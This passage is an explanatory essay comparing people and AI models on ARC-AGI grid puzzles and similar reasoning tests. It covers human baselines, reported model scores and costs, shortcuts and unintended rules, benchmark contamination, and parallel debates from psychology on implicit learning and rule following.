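| Solved by someone | All but a small number of public tasks; all private tasks | 100%, by at least two people |

The last row can be near 100% even when most people fail. Suppose ten people try a task, and each has the same chance of solving it independently of the others:

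| Chance that one person succeeds | At least one of ten succeeds | At least two of ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 62% |
| 40% | 99% | 95% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 99.8% |

If a designer started with 1,000 tasks of the kind in the first row and kept only those that at least two people solved, about 620 would remain. People would collectively have solved 100% of them, although the average person would fail four out of five. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks are much easier than that, but their collective human score of 100% also comes from selecting tasks. A benchmark that kept only tasks that at least two AI models had solved would also give models a collective score of 100%.

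Checking that someone has solved a task is a good way to confirm that it is possible and that its examples are clear enough. But a single system is better compared with an individual person than with a group in which only one member has to solve each task, and the result depends on which person is chosen. A system that scores 70% on ARC-AGI-2 beats the average tester but would score lower than a good one.

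The 60% figure is also uncertain because, as the blog post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out, it is unclear which tasks the average covers. On the easier public training tasks, about 6.4 of the nine or ten people who tried each task succeeded. If the 60% includes many of these easier tasks, the average on the harder evaluation tasks could be below 60%.

### How people search and err

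Most studies of people on ARC give each person only a few tasks. Ahn and colleagues gave 260 people up to 75 tasks each from the ARC-AGI-1 training set, in a version they call CogARC, and recorded every change participants made to the grid. Participants had three tries at each task and learned after each try whether it was right.

A human baseline depends on who takes part and under what conditions, even when the tasks are identical. One group of 40 people worked under supervision on a video call and solved 89.5% of the tasks. A second group of 220 worked alone online and solved 80.1%, with individual scores from 13.7% to 100%. The researchers had already excluded 13 online participants who solved ten tasks or fewer. Supervision may explain some of the gap, but the online group also had to switch between two screens to see the examples.

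People in the online group took a median of 25 seconds to make their first change to the grid, and they paused longer on harder tasks (a correlation of 0.69). A task's difficulty was unrelated to how directly people reached an answer once they started drawing, to the size of the grid, or to the number of colours. Difficulty rose mainly with the complexity of the rule, which the researchers had rated beforehand. So people struggled mostly to find the rule, not to see the grid or fill it in.

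Participants started drawing sooner as the session went on, but their accuracy fell slightly. Fatigue could explain this, since the session lasted up to two hours, but the people who sped up most were not reliably the ones whose accuracy fell most. Each task has its own rule, so solving 50 of them apparently does little to help people solve another.

People often gave exactly the same wrong answer. In one task, the solver must add the missing piece of a rotating pattern in red. Fifty-four people completed it correctly at the first attempt, but three particular wrong grids were together more common than the right one. People reached those grids by different routes, some starting over on the way. In the task where small groups of tiles turn green, most people went almost directly to either the right answer or one of two common mistakes. Such agreement would be very unlikely if errors were random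 slips. It suggests that people shared expectations about the rule that the examples didn't correct. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues found the same when they reconstructed people's wrong rules as programs.

### Scores and costs from 2024 to 2026

Machines made their first large gains on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. The winner of that year's competition scored 53.5% on the private tasks, and another team reached 55.5% but did not release its code. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks within the foundation's spending limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Both scores were above people's average of 64.2% on the public evaluation tasks. OpenAI had trained o3 partly on public ARC training tasks.

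The second version appeared in March 2025, and machine scores fell again. ARC Prize (2025) reported 0% for language models that answered without reasoning and single-digit percentages for reasoning systems. The human average fell only slightly, from 64% on the older evaluation tasks to 60% on the new ones.

Costs were also very uneven. According to eWeek, OpenAI's o1-pro scored 1% at $200 per task. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* gives scores and costs for the leading models of August 2025, and ARC Prize named Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model it had verified that December. The table adds GPT-5.2, from the blog post on the human baseline, and two models from 2026:

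| Reported | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | o1-pro | – | – | 1% | $200 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 65.7% | $0.51 | 9.9% | $0.73 |
| August 2025 | Grok 4 | about 68% | about $1 | about 16% | $2 to $4 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | – | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | – | – | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.0% | $0.02 | 61.4% | $0.04 |
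| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | – | 95.8% | – |

The DeepSeek figures come from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* and are for the model's maximum reasoning effort. The model scored well above Claude Opus 4.5 less than eight months later, at one fifty-fifth of the cost. The foundation's list of November scores gives no cost for GPT-6.2.

GPT-5.2, run inside Poetiq's refinement loop, was the first system to pass the 60% human average, scoring 75% in December 2025. According to The Decoder, one observer objected that the loop was specific to ARC-AGI and might not transfer to other problems. The score was also measured on the public tasks. By the following summer, models were passing 60% on the semi-private tasks without such a loop.

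The leading models now score about the same. In ARC Prize's November results, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 94.2% on ARC-AGI-2 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.8%, just behind GPT-6.2. On ARC-AGI-1, ten entries since June have scored exactly 98.5%, and none is higher. Perhaps they all fail on the same few tasks, which may be ambiguous or contain mistakes. The matching scores can't confirm this, but they mean ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the best models.

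eWeek reported that the panel of people cost $17 per task. According to the blog post, participants were paid $5 per task plus $115 to $150 for attending, so much of the $17 probably went on attendance. At 60% accuracy, a correct answer from the panel cost about $28, compared with about 7 cents from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The 7 cents covers running the model but excludes the cost of training it, just as the panel's figure excludes the cost of the participants' schooling.

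ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says the foundation plots cost beside score because intelligence means solving problems with few resources. But the resources in Chollet's formula are built-in knowledge and experience, not money or computing. A model that trained on a billion similar puzzles could then solve new ones for a fraction of a cent, so it would look excellent on the chart despite doing poorly by the formula. The steep fall in costs matters to anyone who wants to use these models, but it is not evidence that they now need less experience to learn.

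### Which puzzles each finds hard

The move from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 is the clearest case of a change in the puzzles that lowered machines' scores much more than people's. In August 2025 Grok 4 scored 68% on the first version and 16% on the second, a drop of 52 points, compared with about four for people. Some recent models still show a large drop. Reflection's Beam 1.0, which ARC Prize tested in October 2026, scored 74.0% on the first version and 23.5% on the second. GPT-6.2's score drops by only 2.7 points.

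Two solvers with the same total may also fail on different tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 61.4%, about the same as the average tester. ARC Prize lists which public tasks it solved at each of three levels of reasoning effort. Of the first 30 tasks listed, it failed nine at every level, although at least two people had solved each of them. This is a real gap between the model and a panel of people, but three settings of one model are much more alike than ten strangers, so we should expect them to solve fewer tasks between them.

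The same list contains three tasks that the model solved at high effort but failed at maximum effort. Its score on the semi-private tasks rose from 46% at low effort to 61.4% at maximum, so more reasoning helps on average, but some individual successes and failures are due to chance. A single run is therefore weak evidence that a model can't solve a particular puzzle.

The format of the grid can make a puzzle harder for one kind of solver without changing its rule. People see a coloured picture, while a language model usually receives rows of digits, one after another. In a grid 30 cells wide, vertically adjacent cells are about 30 digits apart in the text, so a vertical line of ten cells is spread over roughly 270. A person sees that line at a glance, but the model has to reconstruct it from the positions of the digits. The model does get the exact value of every cell, whereas a person can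 miscount a long row. If the model receives a picture instead, it must first identify the colours and positions correctly, and any mistake there makes the answer wrong even if it finds the right rule.

A researcher can separate these difficulties by changing the format of a puzzle while keeping its rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) does this with ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style tasks grouped by concept. It compares people with three reasoning models, which receive the grids as text or as images, with and without Python tools. It criticises the usual practice of treating accuracy as a measure of underlying ability, since a model may score low on images because it misreads the grids, or high on text because it uses a rule the designer never intended.

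In CogARC, grid size made no difference to people, in grids of up to 21 by 21 cells. So if a model does worse as grids get larger while the rules stay equally complex, its difficulty is probably in reading or writing grids, not in finding rules.

### Is the comparison fair?

Conditions during a test look similar for the person and the model because both see the same few example pairs and neither has seen the hidden rule before, unless the task has leaked. Defenders of the comparison can add that people also arrive with a great deal of preparation from evolution, childhood and school. It seems arbitrary to discount a model's results because of its training while ignoring people's preparation.

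Most people who took part in these studies had probably never seen an ARC puzzle, whereas developers have often trained systems on ARC puzzles or imitations of them. NVARC used more than 100,000. Keeping the test tasks secret stops a system from memorising their answers, but developers can still train it on similar puzzles.

Systems that learn from very little data give some idea of how much preparation matters. Mvakde's small transformer learned from about 1,000 puzzles and no other data, in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. It solved 44% of the public evaluation tasks, on which people averaged 64.2%, and only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Mvakde considers the benchmark still unsolved as a test of learning from little data if we exclude language models and systems that use many synthetic puzzles.

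In this respect, the comparison favors people, who reach their 64% with the help of years of experience. Mvakde's network began training with no knowledge of moving objects or counting, so it had to learn these from the puzzles along with everything else. A fair test of Chollet's definition would need a machine that starts with core knowledge and very little beyond it, and nobody has shown how to build one to that specification.

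The scores therefore show that, after training, the best models can find a new rule of this kind from a few examples more reliably than most people can. This is a real ability, because the hidden tasks have rules of their own and an answer is correct only if every cell is right. But the scores don't measure how much a model had to learn first, which determines its intelligence by Chollet's definition. They are therefore more useful for judging whether a model can do a job than whether machines learn as people do.

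ARC-AGI-1 and 2 also measure only one kind of learning. Each puzzle takes minutes, and CogARC found no benefit from practice, so the format can't show whether a learner improves over time. The research organisation Epoch AI tests this more directly by having models play the same board game ten times. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over the ten games. One game is a narrow basis for a general conclusion, but the test measures whether a model acquires a skill, which is closer to Chollet's definition than a total of solved puzzles.

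### The foundation's conclusion and ARC-AGI-4

The foundation does not take high scores on its benchmarks as proof of general intelligence. GPT-6 Astra came close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3, but R&D World reports that the foundation is cautious because the benchmark's games are bounded and deterministic (the same move in the same situation always has the same effect), while many real problems are open-ended. This caution applies at least as strongly to the grid puzzles, where the solver sees all the information at once and there is one correct answer.

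According to Faisal, the foundation sees 2026 as the year in which AI showed that it could work exhaustively through open problems once someone had stated them formally. It cites the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 to test what it calls the "invention gap", using tasks that require new ideas, not just the use of known ones. Case and Danger also describe the planned benchmark as a test of open-ended innovation.

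A test of invention will be harder to score than a grid puzzle. ARC's designers know the right output for each puzzle in advance, but they can't write down an idea that nobody has had. They will also have to decide what counts as new. The Riemann hypothesis has been open since 1859, and a machine may not be able to help prove it by applying only known ideas.

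## Right answers reached by the wrong rule

Grid puzzles award a point for a correct grid, whatever rule the solver used to produce it. A *shortcut* is a regularity that gives right answers on a test without being the rule its designers meant to measure. Take a multiple-choice test of number series, where the designer has "add two" in mind for 2, 4, 6. A solver could choose 8 for other reasons:

- *The test has a flaw.* If the right option always comes second, the solver can ignore the series.
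- *Another rule gives the same answer.* "Name the next even number" also leads to 8. It fails only on a series such as 1, 3, 5, where it gives 6 instead of 7.
- *The solver remembers a similar item.* Anyone who has often heard "2, 4, 6, 8" can finish the series without any rule.

The remedies differ. Designers can repair a flaw, add items on which the two rules disagree, or write items that nobody has seen.

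### Matrices that gave away the answer

RAVEN, which Chi Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, is a set of 70,000 computer-generated puzzles modelled on Raven's matrices. Each has eight possible answers, so random guessing is right 12.5% of the time. To make the seven wrong answers, the program copied the right one and changed a single attribute each time. Suppose the right answer is a small grey triangle:

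| Options made RAVEN's way | Options after the repair |
|---|---|
| small grey triangle | small grey triangle |
| small grey square | small grey square |
| small grey circle | small black triangle |
| small grey pentagon | small black square |
| medium grey triangle | large grey triangle |
| large grey triangle | large grey square |
| small black triangle | large black triangle |
| small white triangle | large black square |

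In the left column, six of the eight shapes are small, six are grey and five are triangles. A solver who picks the most common size, shade and shape gets the right answer without looking at the matrix. In the right column, every size, shade and shape appears four times, so counting doesn't help.

Sheng Hu and colleagues pointed out the flaw in 2021 and released a repaired version, I-RAVEN. They compared a network called CoPINet with a copy that saw only the options:

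| | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| CoPINet with the matrix | 91.4% | 46.1% |
| CoPINet with the options only | 94.2% | 14.2% |

On the original test, the network did slightly better without the matrix than with it, and both versions beat the 84% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for people. On the repaired test, the version without the matrix did little better than guessing. The version with the matrix still did much better than chance, so it could learn something from the matrices when the shortcut was no longer available.

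Training a network on the answer options alone is an easy check that any designer of a multiple-choice test can run. Barrett and colleagues ran it on their own matrices in 2018.

### Asking solvers for their rules

ARC tasks have no printed options to count, but an unintended rule can still produce the right grid. ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style tasks grouped by concept, is a good place to look for such rules because each task isolates one simple idea, such as "inside and outside". It has 16 concepts, with ten tasks per concept and three test grids per task, for 480 test grids in total. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) gives early scores of 91% for people and 25% for GPT-4.

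Two years later, reasoning models had reached human accuracy. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues asked three of these models for a rule in words as well as a grid. They then sorted the rules by hand as *intended*, *unintended* or *wrong*. An intended rule uses the idea the designer had in mind, an unintended rule fits all the examples in some other way, and a wrong rule doesn't fit the examples. They took the human rules from an earlier study, which had collected but not published them.

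The table gives results for one attempt per grid. The models could run Python code. The last two columns show the share of correct grids that came with an unintended or wrong rule.

| Solver and format | Right grids | Unintended rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 19.3% | 10.7% |
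| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 3.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 6.1% | 33.3% |
| People, images | 73% | 3.2% | 4.1% |

About 27% of o3's right answers to text puzzles therefore rested on a rule the designer didn't intend, compared with about 7% for people.

Many of the unintended rules used the numbers that stand for colours in the text version. In one task, the solver has to find the cells whose colour is out of place and extend that colour upwards. o3 instead let the colour with the higher number overwrite the other, which worked because the misplaced colour happened to have the higher number in both examples. In another task, the solver has to find the bottom shape in a pile. Claude looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, which is often the colour of a partly covered shape.

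A few tasks also had so few plausible answers that a guess would often succeed. In one, the output could only be a line along the top or a line down the right side, so a solver who missed the rule could guess and still be right about half the time.

With images, accuracy instead understated how often Gemini identified the intended rule. Gemini stated that rule for 23.5% of the grids but produced the correct output for only 5.8%. Much of the difficulty was in reading the image, including the number of rows and columns.

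The comparison with people is less certain than it looks in the table. The earlier study collected people's rules only for correct grids, and the team could not classify 18.8% of those rules. If all the unclear rules were unintended or wrong, the human share would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be smaller than 20 points. People also saw only coloured pictures, so they could not have used the number codes. Classifying the rules took judgement, and pairs of raters agreed on 85% of a sample.

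### Familiarity with the benchmark

A model trained on a benchmark's puzzles may do well on them for reasons that don't carry over to other material, which researchers call *contamination*. In the simplest form, the model remembers the answers. Keeping the test tasks hidden prevents this, but familiarity with the format is harder to prevent.

When Chollet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize's software gave the model grids of digits without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those digits, so it must have learned the colour code in training. Chollet and colleagues think such familiarity helps models on ARC-AGI-1 and 2, but they could not measure how much it helps or tell whether developers had caused it on purpose. A model that has seen many ARC puzzles has also learned what kinds of rules ARC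 uses, although the colours alone don't reveal the rule of a hidden task.

One way to estimate the effect is to change the digits, much as a shuffled alphabet changes letter strings. Beger and colleagues replaced each digit with a symbol, such as ! for 0 and ? for 1, and gave GPT-5.2 the public evaluation tasks. It kept most of its accuracy, but its average over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The rules were unchanged, so part of the original score depended on the usual digits. Symbols may also be harder for a language model to process, so overfitting may not explain the whole drop.

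Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues wrote a program that generates new tasks for the 16 ConceptARC concepts, and checked 1,600 of them by hand (*ConceptARC at Scale*, 2026). Eight open reasoning models averaged 54.4% on the original tasks, which have been public since 2023, and 31.2% on the new ones. Having seen the original tasks in training could explain the models' higher scores on them, but the new tasks may also be harder. For instance, the original counting tasks usually show the count as separate bars, while the new ones draw it as stripes over the input grid.

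### More than one use of a rule

Each of the new tasks has three examples and ten test grids, which makes it harder to succeed by luck. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. If it had either applied the right rule perfectly or missed it altogether on each task, it would have solved all ten grids on about 63% of the tasks. It solved all ten on only 23%, although it solved at least one on 93%.

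These partial successes don't always mean the model has the wrong rule. A model that has the right rule but a 10% chance of slipping on each grid would get all ten right only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. Still, the result means one correct grid is weak evidence that a model can solve the task reliably.

Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small image-processing network on the examples alone. With three examples per task, it solved all ten test grids on 2% of tasks. With 24 examples, it solved all ten on 58%, more than any of the reasoning models. Extra examples help any network learn, but they also eliminate wrong rules that happened to fit the first three.

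*PotARCin* tests a rule by asking for five different uses of it. Given the examples of an ARC-AGI-1 task, a model has to:

1. write a program that carries out the rule;
2. judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it;
3. make up a new pair that follows it;
4. repair a pair that breaks it;
5. work backwards from an output to a possible input.

Five models from early 2026 tried the 400 public training tasks. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the correct grid on 84% to 89% of them. All five models got every one of the five uses right 25 to 52 percentage points less often than they got the grid right. Some of that drop comes from requiring five successes at once, since a model that got each use right 90% of the time, independently, would get all five right only 59% of the time. But the ranking of the models also changed. MiniMax M2.5 produced the correct grid more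 often than Kimi K2.5 (73% to 63%) but got all five uses right less often (21% to 39%).

The models' answers were also inconsistent. When a model wrote a correct program but got another part wrong, the wrong answer disagreed with its program about four times in five. So in most of these cases the model was not consistently applying a mistaken rule. However, each part ran in a fresh session, so the model had to infer the rule again without seeing its program. A person would normally remember the rule from one question to the next. The benchmark also has no human scores for the five uses, so it can't show that people are more consistent.

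The results are good evidence that accuracy on grids can mislead, but weak evidence about how often the newest models use a wrong rule. The models tested mostly ran at low reasoning effort, and they did not include the ones that nearly reached the maximum on ARC-AGI-2 in November.

### The same dispute about people

Psychologists had faced the same problem long before. In 1967 Arthur Reber reported experiments on *artificial grammars*, sets of rules about which letters may follow which. People study strings that follow a hidden grammar, such as MTTV and VXVT, and then judge whether new strings follow it too. According to *Intact Implicit Learning in Schizophrenia*, people typically classify 60% to 80% of the strings correctly but can't report the rules. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey, describes a small experiment in which people were right 65% of the time even when they said they were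 guessing. Reber concluded that his participants had absorbed the grammar unconsciously.

Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, proposed the simpler explanation that people remember which pairs of letters they have seen. XX never occurs in the study's grammar, so anyone who knows the pairs can reject VXXV without knowing any rule about whole strings. Perruchet and Pacteau tested this explanation on 264 students in three experiments.

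In the first, some students studied 20 whole strings for ten minutes, while others studied only a list of letter pairs taken from them. The second group could not know which letters may start a string. On test strings that began with a permitted letter, students who had seen whole strings were right 59.3% of the time, and those who had seen only pairs were right 61.0% of the time.

The second experiment separated the two explanations. Some wrong strings contained a forbidden pair, while others contained only permitted pairs, but in the wrong place. For example, VR and RX both occur in correct strings, but VRX is not allowed. Perruchet and Pacteau measured success as the share of wrong strings that students rejected minus the share of correct strings they rejected, so guessing gives zero. Students scored 19.6 on forbidden pairs and 7.0 on misplaced ones. Their score on misplaced pairs was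 still better than that of students who had studied random strings, so they had learned a little more than a list of pairs.

In the third experiment, students rated how sure they were of having seen each possible pair. Perruchet and Pacteau then calculated that a student who rejected every string with an unfamiliar pair would score 18.9 on the first experiment's test, where students had scored 17.2. The students could recognise the pairs, so the knowledge that explained their judgements wasn't unconscious.

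Reber's counterargument came from a 1977 study with Selma Lewis, in which people rearranged jumbled letters into correct strings. How often they produced each pair of letters correlated with how often it occurs in the whole grammar (0.72), but not with how often it occurred in the strings they had studied (0.04). Reber took this as evidence that they had learned the underlying structure. Perruchet and Pacteau replied that the jumbled letters came from the strings people hadn't studied, which pushed people towards the pairs common in those strings. Pair frequencies also varied much less in the studied strings, which makes a high correlation difficult to get.

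A better test changes the letters but keeps the grammar, so remembered pairs are useless. In a later reply to their critics, *Implicit Acquisition of Abstract Knowledge About Artificial Grammar* (1991), Perruchet and Pacteau accept that such tests may reveal real abstraction. But people may consciously work out how the new letters correspond to the old ones during the test, rather than learning an abstract rule beforehand. The dispute has lasted partly because the usual grammars are poorly suited to settling it. *Cross-cultural differences in implicit learning of chunks versus symmetries* explains that the permitted groups of two or three letters capture most of such a grammar's structure.

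People can also keep a rule that works after a better one becomes available. In 1942 Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out an amount of water using three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, one fills the largest jar, pours off the 21 once and the 3 twice:

127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

The same long method solved several more problems. The next problem had jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The long method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3. Most people who had practised the long method kept using it, whereas hardly anyone without the practice did. A later problem had jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25. The long method gives 42 here, so only the short one (28 − 3) works, and many of those who had practised the long method failed to solve it. Their earlier answers had all been right, so the limits of their method did not show until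 this problem.

### Rules or patterns

Some researchers think that people look for rules, while networks pick up statistical patterns. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*. The player uncovers tiles on a 7-by-7 board, trying to find all the red ones while hitting as few blue ones as possible. The red tiles are arranged according to one of eight rules, such as symmetry, a rectangle, or a shape and its copy.

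For each rule, the researchers also made boards with similar statistics but without the rule. They trained a network to predict a hidden tile from all the others. Starting from a random board, they hid one tile at a time and recoloured it according to the network's prediction, going over the whole board 20 times. The resulting boards had about as many red tiles and matching neighbours as the originals, but they often broke the rule.

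People did better on the boards that followed a rule. A network trained on each kind of board by trial and error did better, on average, on the matched boards without a rule. So did three other types of network, including a transformer. In some cases, a network trained only on rule-following boards did better on the matched boards, which it had never seen, than on new boards that followed the same rule as its training boards.

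There were exceptions. People did no better with symmetry than without it, and the main network did better with rectangles and crosses than on their matched boards. Kumar and colleagues also note that a neural network produced the matched boards, so these may contain patterns that are easy for networks to learn. People already knew what a rectangle is, while the networks were trained only on their own boards. The experiment therefore shows a difference between people and small networks trained on one task, which may not apply to large language models.

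Others doubt that people are so different from language models. Studdiford and Lupyan also asked both about everyday events. If soup is on the stove and someone turns the stove on, people and models both answer that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table when someone turns the stove on, it should get colder, but both often still answer that it gets warmer. A person with a working mental model of stoves and soup should find the two questions equally easy. Carelessness doesn't explain the errors, because a second group tended to repeat them when asked the same questions again. But some of the errors may arise because, in ordinary conversation, people expect a speaker who mentions a stove to have a reason.

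The researchers then found that some units inside the models responded mainly to a question's content and others mainly to its structure. Disturbing these units showed that the content-sensitive ones mattered most for the models' similarity to people. This is causal evidence about the models, but the argument about people still rests on the similarity between their answers and the models'. The strongest models tested resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right, compared with 71% for people.

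Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, accept that language models make statistical inferences about text but deny that they perform *abduction*, which means reasoning from evidence to the hypothesis that would best explain it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who reasons to the best explanation forms hypotheses and weighs them against the evidence.
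2. A language model produces likely continuations of a text and has no means of checking them against the world.
3. The text it learned from contains a great many human explanations, so its continuations often have the same form.
4. Its output therefore looks like abduction, but no abduction takes place.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Training a model to predict text doesn't determine what it computes to predict well. The attention heads that complete ABA patterns in Llama3-70B keep track of slots and fill them with new items, which is a way of applying a rule. In a grid puzzle, the evidence is in the input, so a model can check a hypothesis against the examples without access to the world. Some systems go further and run a program on every example. Floridi and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that needing such additions proves their point. They may be right about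 the model alone, but that leaves open whether the complete system performs abduction.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as following a rule. If it means getting every case right regardless of content, people often fail too. There is good evidence that both people and models meet a weaker standard, using a general rule some of the time.

### Telling a rule from a shortcut

The most direct evidence of which rule a solver is using comes from cases where rival rules give different answers. In one ConceptARC task, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to remove the two smallest shapes, using the colour numbers to break ties, which also fitted all the examples. A new grid with its largest object at the top would show which rule a solver was using, because only the intended rule removes that object.

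The number of correct answers matters less than whether the test cases are ones where the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. If a shortcut works on half of all new grids, a solver relying on it has about one chance in a thousand of getting ten right in a row. But if the shortcut works on all ten, those grids provide no evidence against it. Claude's rule for the bottom shape in a pile would have given the right answer on all three of that task's test grids.

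A tester also has to think of the rival rule before building such a case. Stated rules help because they suggest which cases to try, but they are less useful as proof. The people in Reber's experiments judged strings well without being able to state a rule, and a model can write a correct program and then contradict it. Beger and colleagues found that the models' rules matched their grids in over 90% of the cases they examined, but a rule that describes one answer may still fail to predict the next. A program is easier to test than a sentence, since anyone can run it on new cases.

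Internal tests can show which information a learner uses. Mondorf and colleagues compared the activity inside Qwen3.5-27B for pairs of tasks. In the layer where the effect was strongest, 73% of comparisons (against 50% by chance) found that the activity for a task was closer to that for a task with the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, than to that for a task with a different operation. Matching the tasks for visual appearance barely changed this result. The model therefore represents something general about what a task requires, but it may not use that information to produce its answer. To find out, researchers would have to change the activity and see whether the answer changes as the rule predicts.

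Researchers can do this with open models such as Qwen. For most commercial models, only the developer has the required access. With people, researchers still have to rely mainly on well-chosen questions.
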